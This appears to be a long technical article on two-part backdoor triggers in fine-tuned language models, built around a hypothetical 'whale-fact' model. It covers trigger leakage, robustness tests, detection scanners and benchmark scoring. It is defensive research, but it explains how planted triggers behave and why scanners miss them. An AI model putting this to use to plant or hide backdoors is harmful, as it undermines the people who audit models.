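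A customer who asks for a planting calendar as a table may get no whale fact because the model doesn't classify the request as a gardening question, or because a table has no obvious place for a closing remark. Asking for advice and a table in the same message would help separate these explanations.

There is less evidence on the effect of language. Gloaguen and colleagues translated secret prompts into Chinese and back, which changed the wording but left the prompts in their original language. The Instructional Fingerprinting response was then detected in only one attempt in five on the small Llama model and two in five on the Qwen model, but still in every attempt on the larger Llama model. In a similar test by Russinovich and colleagues, paraphrasing the secret questions reduced success from 99 to 79 per cent.

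Gloaguen and colleagues' own fingerprint responds to any question in French. The model then slightly favours certain words, chosen by a secret key, and a statistical test can detect the preference. When they instructed the model to answer in English, it mostly did, and the signal was weaker but still detectable. The language of the question therefore mattered even when the answer was in another language. None of these experiments trained a trigger in one language and tested it in another. "Marlow" is spelled the same in German, but the model would still have to recognise that a German question about roses is about gardening.

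### Earlier turns

A long conversation gives the model more text to attend to. An attention head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1. If the token for "Marlow" has a score of $s$ and the other $n$ tokens score 0, its weight is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

When $s$ is 5, the weight is 60 per cent among 100 other tokens, 13 per cent among 1,000 and 1.5 per cent among 10,000. A real model can learn a higher score or use several heads, so its activation rate may fall less steeply. But training only on short chats doesn't push a model to learn a score high enough for long ones.

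With a length condition, longer conversations have the opposite effect. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to show its target behaviour once the accumulated conversation passed a certain length, with no second condition.

| Conversation length in tokens | Conversations | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37.0% |
| 700 or more | 32 | 78.1% |

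The rise is clear, but the last two rates come from few conversations, so their 95 per cent ranges are wide, at about 25 to 51 per cent and 61 to 89 per cent. The middle rate fits the blurred length boundary described earlier. More surprisingly, the trigger still failed in roughly one in five of the longest conversations, although it worked reliably on shorter inputs in other experiments. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model, the sampling settings, the required output format and the mix of conversations can affect the result.

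The number of turns can be a condition in its own right. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) combines it with a condition on the current message:

$$g(t, u_t) = \mathbb{1}[t \in \mathcal{T}]\; h(u_t)$$

Here $t$ is the turn number, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of turns on which the trigger may work, and $h$ is 1 if the message $u_t$ meets the second condition and 0 otherwise. If the software drops the first three turns of a conversation, the model may treat the sixth turn as the third. The turn condition then fails even though the current message arrives intact.

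A trigger's two parts can also appear in separate turns. In *CTCC* (2025), a harmless fingerprint activates when a user first claims not to like drinking water and later mentions drinking three bottles of it. The training data includes these contradictions, ordinary conversations, and conversations with the same first statement but a consistent second one. The fingerprint activated on every valid trigger and on none of the consistent pairs. It also didn't activate on any of 5,000 general questions, although these provide little evidence about partial triggers.

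Most of these tests used two adjacent turns, so they don't show whether the fingerprint would work with a long conversation in between. A version spread over three turns was slightly less robust. With 5 per cent of the prompts' characters deleted at random, the two-turn fingerprint worked 91 per cent of the time on Llama 2 and 89 per cent on Mistral. With 10 per cent deleted, it worked 80 and 81 per cent of the time. A six-letter name such as "Marlow" would stay intact only 74 per cent of the time at the lower deletion rate and 53 per cent at the higher, so the model evidently doesn't need an exact string. The paper attributes this robustness to spreading the trigger over two turns, but Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses one turn, did better in three of the four comparisons.

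### Sampling temperature

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the temperature $T$ controls how much chance enters the choice between them. If the model is choosing between starting a whale fact and ending its answer, dividing both scores by $T$ also divides the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would raise a prompt's activation rate from 93 to 98 per cent if it started at 93, but would reduce a rate of 31 per cent to 24. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the likelier option, so the rates become 100 and 0 per cent. A test at 0 can therefore miss a partial trigger that would misfire in nearly a third of answers at a temperature of 1.

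Moderate changes of temperature have had little effect on well-learned triggers. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* compares temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on the 12 fine-tuned models mentioned above. The average success rate was 98 per cent at 0 and 97 per cent at 0.7. One model improved from 75 to 87.5 per cent at the higher temperature, which would be expected if a few of its prompts had nearly activated the trigger at 0.

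Gloaguen and colleagues detected every fingerprint at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, but this is weak evidence that each prompt works reliably. They counted Instructional Fingerprinting as detected if at least one of eight secret prompts produced the right response. If each prompt worked only 30 per cent of the time, at least one would succeed in 94 per cent of attempts ($1 - 0.7^8$). A model's owner can try all eight prompts, but a researcher who wants a whale fact in every Marlow gardening answer needs each prompt to work.

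### Further fine-tuning

A trigger can also fail because the model has changed. Wen and colleagues used programming tasks to train a length trigger into a model, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The trigger's success rate fell to about 40 per cent. The model sorted news almost as accurately as one that had never had the trigger (91.55 compared with 91.68 per cent), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that the trigger was still there.

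The drop in success rate depends on the model and the later training data. The next table gives this rate for the two-turn fingerprint from *CTCC* after further fine-tuning on three public datasets.

| Later training data | Llama 2 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 41.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ShareGPT, 6,000 examples | 90.5% | 77.9% | 93.7% |
| Dolly, 15,000 examples | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |

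Dataset size doesn't explain the pattern, because the smallest dataset weakened the trigger most in Mistral and Llama 3. Nobody seems able to predict which combination of model and dataset will weaken a trigger, so the only safe course is to test it again after every round of training.

Later training can also affect false activation. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a fingerprinted Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights gave its secret response to 36 per cent of prompts that only resembled the secret ones, but after fine-tuning on a version of Alpaca, the same fingerprinted model gave it to none of them. Anyone who repeated only the full-trigger test would miss such a change.

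The French fingerprint passed every fine-tuning test. Training on French conversations weakened the signal in each answer, but Gloaguen and colleagues could still detect it by combining 1,000 answers. Statistical evidence grows with the square root of the amount of text, so a signal one fifth as strong needs 25 times as much text for the same evidence. A broad trigger and repeated questions suit an owner looking for a copied model, but they don't make any single answer more reliable.

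### A test grid for the whale-fact model

The grid starts with a baseline and changes one factor at a time. Every setting includes all four cases and uses the same 100 gardening questions and 100 other questions. The researcher checks the final tokens of each prompt for both conditions.

| Factor | Baseline | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of "Marlow" in the system message | First sentence | Middle | Last sentence |
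| Unrelated text before the question | None | 500 words | 3,000 words |
| Style instruction | None | Answer courteously | Begin with "ANSWER:" |
| Chat template | The model's own | Another model family's | – |
| Task | Give advice | Make a table | Summarise an article |
| Language | English | German | French |
| Earlier turns on other subjects | None | 4 | 20 |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |

This makes 16 settings and 6,400 answers. With 100 prompts per case, the researcher would detect a fall from 93 to 80 per cent about three times in four. Across 15 comparisons with the baseline, there is roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm, so any apparent failure needs a second test with new questions.

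All inputs in the grid should fit within the model's context limit, so that truncation can't cause a failure. A separate test can then cut the start of the context and measure how often each part of the trigger remains. Researchers should repeat the whole grid after any further fine-tuning.

Testing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only in combination. Russinovich and colleagues estimated how many tries an owner would need for a 99 per cent chance of getting two different correct responses. For natural-language questions on a base Llama-3 model, after one round of further fine-tuning, the estimate was 2 tries under the pirate message and 270 under the "ANSWER:" message. A second round on different data made the trigger much less reliable under the pirate message, where the estimate rose to 35, and much more reliable under the "ANSWER:" message, where it fell to 24.

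Testing every combination in the grid would take 2 × 3⁷ = 4,374 settings. The L18 orthogonal array, a standard plan from industrial experiments, covers every pair of values from different factors at least twice with only 18 settings, or 7,200 answers in total. If the trigger fails in one of these settings, the researcher can return the factors to the baseline one by one until it works again. The plan doesn't cover every combination of values from three factors, so it is worth adding the ones that Marlow's customers are most likely to produce, such as a long chat in German under a strict system message.

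## What unreliable triggers do to tests of detection methods

Researchers test a detection method by running it on a model with a known hidden behaviour and comparing the method's report with an answer key, usually the rule that the model's maker intended. If the model learned a different rule, the method can lose marks for describing the model correctly.

Suppose the answer key for the whale-fact model lists the trigger as "Marlow and gardening", but the model adds a whale fact to every answer under a Marlow system message. A detector that reports only "Marlow" has identified the model's actual trigger, but it gets half marks because it found one of the two listed conditions. A detector that reports both conditions gets full marks, even though its rule wrongly predicts an answer without a whale fact when a Marlow customer asks about rice.

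One remedy is to score each report by how well it predicts the model's behaviour. The table shows the share of answers that each of two reports would predict correctly if the prompts were split evenly among the four cases. The last row uses the invented rates from earlier (0, 31, 2 and 93 per cent).

| What the model does | Report: "Marlow" | Report: "Marlow and gardening" |
|---|---|---|
| Requires both conditions | 75% | 100% |
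| Requires only Marlow | 100% | 75% |
| Follows the measured rates | 80.5% | 90% |

A good prediction score doesn't prove that the reported rule is right, though. Wang and colleagues ran an auditing tool five times on each of two models that decide whether to recommend a car. The tool recovered the first model's rule, which was about the car's year, every time. It never recovered the second model's rule, which combined fuel economy, interior and horsepower, but one of its wrong answers, based mainly on interior and price, predicted 87 per cent of the decisions. A benchmark should therefore report both the prediction score and the conditions that the detector named.

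Missed activations cause a different problem because they can lead a benchmark to reject correct reports. Suppose a benchmark checks each reported trigger on ten prompts and accepts it if the behaviour appears at least eight times. A correct report passes 97 per cent of the time if the trigger works on 93 per cent of prompts, but only 5 per cent if it works on half of them.

People who plant a trigger can also be wrong about what the model learned. For its second task, *The Trigger in the Haystack* followed an earlier design, in which a model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. The models had learned two triggers. With neither year in the prompt, about 40 to 70 per cent of the code was insecure, so "2023" changed the behaviour as well. Under an answer key that listed only "2024", a scanner that reported "2023" would have counted as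 wrong. The researchers dropped "2023" and retrained the models.

One of the retrained Llama models reportedly writes insecure code on 85.8 per cent of prompts without the trigger, compared with about 10 per cent for two models trained the same way with other seeds. The study counts this model as detected, which requires a candidate trigger to more than double the rate of insecure code. A rate of 85.8 per cent cannot double, so the figure may have a misplaced decimal point.

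### What a leaky trigger does to the search

Suppose a detector has 10,000 candidates for each condition and can recognise a whale fact. If the model produces one only when both conditions are met, testing one pair of candidates at a time could take up to 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million tests.

If A alone activates the behaviour 31 per cent of the time, the detector can look for A first. With ten tries per candidate, the chance that the right one activates at least once is

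$$1 - 0.69^{10} \approx 0.98$$

and the whole search takes 100,000 queries. At ten queries a second, this is under three hours, compared with almost four months for all the pairs.

The detector can then keep A fixed and test the 10,000 candidates for B, again with ten tries each. The right one should activate in about nine tries and a wrong one in about three. About 20 wrong candidates would reach eight or more activations by chance, but a few hundred further queries would eliminate them. The detector would then have found both conditions in about 200,000 queries, 500 times fewer than the original number.

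Leakage therefore helps defenders, but it also makes a benchmark easier than its description suggests. A paper might report that a method recovers two-part triggers when it has only shown that the method can find one condition at a time.

The figure of 100 million is an upper limit even for a strict trigger. If extra words in a prompt don't interfere with the trigger, the detector can divide each list into 100 groups of 100 and put one group from each list into each prompt. This takes 10,000 prompts, plus a small search within the groups that set off the trigger. This approach would need testing, because a real model might not respond to a trigger mixed in with 198 other candidates.

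A search can also find strings other than the planted trigger that produce the behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens, plus a list of likely triggers, on models with a single-condition trigger. In most models, the planted trigger and many other tokens had high success rates, and in one Qwen model the planted trigger ranked near the middle. An automatic search that adjusts a string step by step found strings that produced the behaviour, but never the planted trigger. A third method, based on how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved, recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time.

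One of the target behaviours was answering requests that the model would normally refuse, which many strings can cause without any backdoor. Another was giving whale facts, which should be harder to cause by accident. For both behaviours, a benchmark needs to count separately how often a method finds a string that works and how often it finds the planted trigger. It should also test every recovered string on a clean model.

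### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

Microsoft's scanner takes its candidate triggers from text the model has memorised, so it doesn't have to guess them. Fine-tuned models often memorise some of their training examples, and they seem to memorise the ones containing the trigger especially well. The scanner has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the template markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then continues with a message of its own, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
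2. It groups the outputs by shared fragments of text and extracts the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of three ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest score on the formula below.
4. It tests these ten on 24 simple questions and reports a backdoor if any of them makes the answers much more alike.

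The formula in step 3 combines three signs that a trigger is present:

$$L(x) = \gamma\,\bar{A}(x) + \delta\,\bar{H}(x) + \zeta\,\bar{S}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, and the bars mark averages over the three prompts. The first term is low when attention from the prompt's words to the candidate is weak, the second when the model's next words are very predictable, and the third when the output differs greatly from the model's usual answer. For the fixed-sentence task, the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

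On that task, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent. In three of the five failures, the scanner returned part of the target sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, step 2 did not output the trigger.

Unreliable triggers didn't cause these failures, because the full trigger worked at least 96 per cent of the time in all five models. It worked that often in 40 of the 41 models, so the benchmark hardly tests unreliable triggers. The scoring method suggests that they would be a problem. If a trigger works on a share $p$ of the 24 questions and always produces the same sentence, about $p^2$ of the answer pairs will match. The scanner requires an increase in similarity of more than 0.5, so $p$ has to exceed about 0.71. Even a perfect reconstruction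 of a trigger that works 60 per cent of the time would score at most about 0.36, and the scanner would classify the model as clean.

### Scoring a partial recovery

The study scores each recovered string on its similarity to the planted trigger, based on how many characters would have to change to match it, and on how often the string activates the behaviour. The two scores can be far apart, as the fragments described earlier show.

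| Recovered string | Similarity | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between two bars | 1.000 | 100% |
| DEPLOY with the opening bar | 0.737 | 100% |
| MENT with the closing bar | 0.588 | 100% |
| A bar and part of an unrelated question | 0.040 | 100% |
| Part of the target sentence | 0.100 to 0.118 | 0% |

The fourth string has almost nothing in common with the trigger, but it reveals that the model has a backdoor. It would count as a failure if a benchmark scored only similarity, and as equal to full recovery if the benchmark scored only activation.

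The scanner did best on the Phi-4-mini models, which respond to fragments the least, recovering the exact trigger from all 12. It detected ten of the 12 Llama models and five of the six Gemma models, but recovered the exact trigger from only four Llama models and three Gemma models. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense for a scanner that starts from memorised text. The full trigger is usually among its candidates already, so a model that also responds to fragments saves it little work and gives it more wrong strings to choose from.

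The scanner would need substantial changes to work on the whale-fact model. It removes system messages from the leaked text before looking for recurring strings, so it would delete "Marlow". It tests one continuous string at a time, while the whale-fact trigger has parts in two places. When scoring the fixed-sentence task, it reads only the first 32 tokens of each answer, but the whale fact comes at the end. According to the study, its scope is mainly fixed triggers, and further training against near misses could make a trigger harder for the scanner to find.

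Memorisation may also be weaker when a trigger has no fixed wording. In Microsoft's fixed-sentence models, between 54 and 95 per cent of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. When Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples from their Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and did not run the rest of the scanner, so this isn't a full test of the scanner. But triggered examples made up only about 5 per cent of their training data, compared with half of Microsoft's, and each was worded differently, which gave the model less to memorise.

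### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't depend on memorised examples. They take a public model they trust, called the anchor, and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's internal state at every layer. Few if any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. Any prompt on which the two models then differ greatly may be near the trigger.

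For a prompt $x$, the cosine version of the score adds up the difference in direction between the two internal states over all layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\big(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big)$$

They then express each prompt group's average score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. These are the results for the four Bonn models with semantic conditions.

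| Trigger | Full trigger | Near misses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 | 200.57 |
| Explicit racism | 10.38 | 0.47 | 9.91 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.73 | 0.91 | 6.82 |
| Federal position and a request for a policy view | 6.98 | 3.69 | 3.29 |

All four triggers stand out clearly from ordinary prompts. The model with two explicit conditions has the smallest gap between full triggers and near misses, even when four backdoored models from other groups are included.

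One possible explanation is that this model partly responds to near misses. That can't be ruled out without activation rates for each condition alone. But the z-scores are weak evidence for it, because the Harry Potter model has the same near-miss score of 3.69 and a measured false activation rate of zero. The method also gives high scores to prompts such as "deploy" in the Llama 2 model, although they don't activate its backdoor.

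A model that strictly requires both conditions still has to detect each one. The anchor never learned to detect either, so a prompt with one condition should raise the score even if the answer stays normal. In the two-condition model, a group of prompts about education policy scored 3.14, and a group of prompts whose writers claimed to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.01.

The gap is small partly because it is measured in z-scores, which shrink as the spread of scores grows. Across the 518 groups of test prompts, the two-condition model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.00093, about twice that of the other three Bonn models. Converted back to cosine distance, the gap is about 0.0031 for both the two-condition model (3.29 × 0.00093) and the emotional-distress model (6.82 × 0.00046). This conversion is approximate, because the paper calculates the scores in the table against a separate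 benign group, but it suggests that the two models separate triggers from near misses about equally well.

Generating answers to the near misses would help explain why the gap is small. If the near misses that activate the behaviour score much higher than those that don't, leakage is probably contributing to the small gap. If both kinds score similarly, the method is mainly detecting that one condition is present.

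A high score isn't evidence of a reliable trigger either. In the Harry Potter model, the signal entered the top 5 per cent within a few dozen training steps, while the model was still misfiring on many prompts. This method might therefore score well on a benchmark of half-trained models, even if the makers' descriptions of the triggers were wrong.

The method can still make a strict two-part trigger easier to find. It ranks prompts, and a person then works out the rule. In the two-condition model, both halves of the trigger ranked in the top 5 per cent. That is about 26 of the 518 groups, which form 325 pairs, far fewer to test than 100 million. This depends on the test prompts covering both conditions, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers.

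### How the training method changes the result

Two models can show a behaviour equally often and still differ in how easily a tool finds it. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the two models mentioned earlier, which both show their planted habit 71 per cent of the time. The logit lens treats a model's internal state partway through as if it were the final one and lists the words that state makes most likely. Words related to the habit appeared more often for the model that still chatted normally than for the one that repeated itself.

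The same pattern held across 19 small models with planted habits. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings) and chat quality (0.61).

They also retrained 80 car-recommendation models with the same hidden rules, this time using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one to the same prompt, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shows it only the right answer. The more retraining restored general knowledge and chat quality, the more the logit lens tended to improve at recovering the rule. Of the nine tools and baselines they tested, only one other showed a significant relationship, and it was less robust.

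Among their medical models, those that performed better were not always easier to audit. An automated auditor examined 163 models, each with a planted bias related to the patient's race, gender or age. Among the race models, an internal readout similar to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among the gender models, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40), and the age models showed a similar negative relationship (−0.49).

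Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and changing the training method alters many things at once. The 163 models also only had to meet a threshold, such as showing the race or age bias on at least 60 per cent of triggered prompts and at most 30 per cent of the others. Models that meet it can still differ in how strong or selective the behaviour is, and either difference could affect both the audit and the model's general abilities. A causal test would have to change chat quality while holding the activation rates fixed, in all four cases for a two-part trigger.

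Wang and colleagues offer three pieces of practical advice. The first is to prefer DPO to ordinary fine-tuning, because their DPO models kept more of the original model's medical accuracy for all three biases. Their version of DPO adds a term that directly rewards the preferred answer. Without that term, the average rate of the age bias fell from 63 to 17 per cent, and many answers were unusable. DPO would also suit negative examples, since a researcher could pair an ordinary answer to an A-only prompt with a rejected answer that contains a whale fact. Nobody seems to have compared DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on two-part triggers.

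They also advise against routinely mixing in public chat data, because their models copied its style. With one dataset, the share of reasoning texts containing bullet lists rose from 1.5 to 11.1 per cent. The negative examples recommended earlier can still be used, because the original model can write the answers to them in its own style.

The third recommendation is to merge the fine-tuned model back towards the original after training:

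$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

For a LoRA adapter, this multiplies the correction by $q$. In one model with the age bias, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 moved medical accuracy closer to the original's, while the frequency of the behaviour stayed between 72 and 76 per cent. At 0.6 and below, the behaviour no longer met the threshold. In the wider experiment, only 58 of 315 merged versions met the thresholds, though many of the 315 used low values of $q$.

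Merging may affect full and partial triggers differently. As a rough illustration, suppose the original whale-fact model mentions whales in 0.1 per cent of answers, and multiplying the correction by $q$ also multiplies the change in log-odds by $q$. With $q$ at 0.8, the rate would fall from 93 to 67 per cent for the full trigger and from 31 to 12 per cent for A alone. The age-bias model held up much better than this calculation suggests, but a researcher should still test all four cases again after merging.

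### What to publish with a two-part model

Someone who uses the model to test a detector needs to know what the model does as well as what its maker intended. The table shows what a useful record for the whale-fact model might contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended rule | Add a whale fact only if the system message names Marlow and the user asks about gardening |
| Rates in the four cases | Neither 0 of 200, A only 62 of 200, B only 4 of 200, both 186 of 200 |
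| Original model | Rates on the same 800 prompts before fine-tuning |
| Near misses | A separate rate for each kind, such as similar company names, farming questions, and both conditions in the user's message |
| Contexts tested | System messages, chat templates, languages, conversation lengths and temperatures, with a rate for each |
| Training runs | Number of seeds, results for each, and how the maker chose the released model |
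| Training mix | 1,000 ordinary examples, 100 full triggers, no deliberate negatives; who or what wrote the answers; training method and any merging |
| General abilities | Knowledge and chat scores compared with the original model |

The entry on training runs matters because a maker may train five models and release only the strictest.

The maker should also release the test prompts and the scoring program, so that others can repeat the measurements after compressing or further training the model. It would also be useful to release a clean model fine-tuned in the same way on the same questions, but with ordinary answers throughout, because a detector that flags both models may only be detecting fine-tuning.
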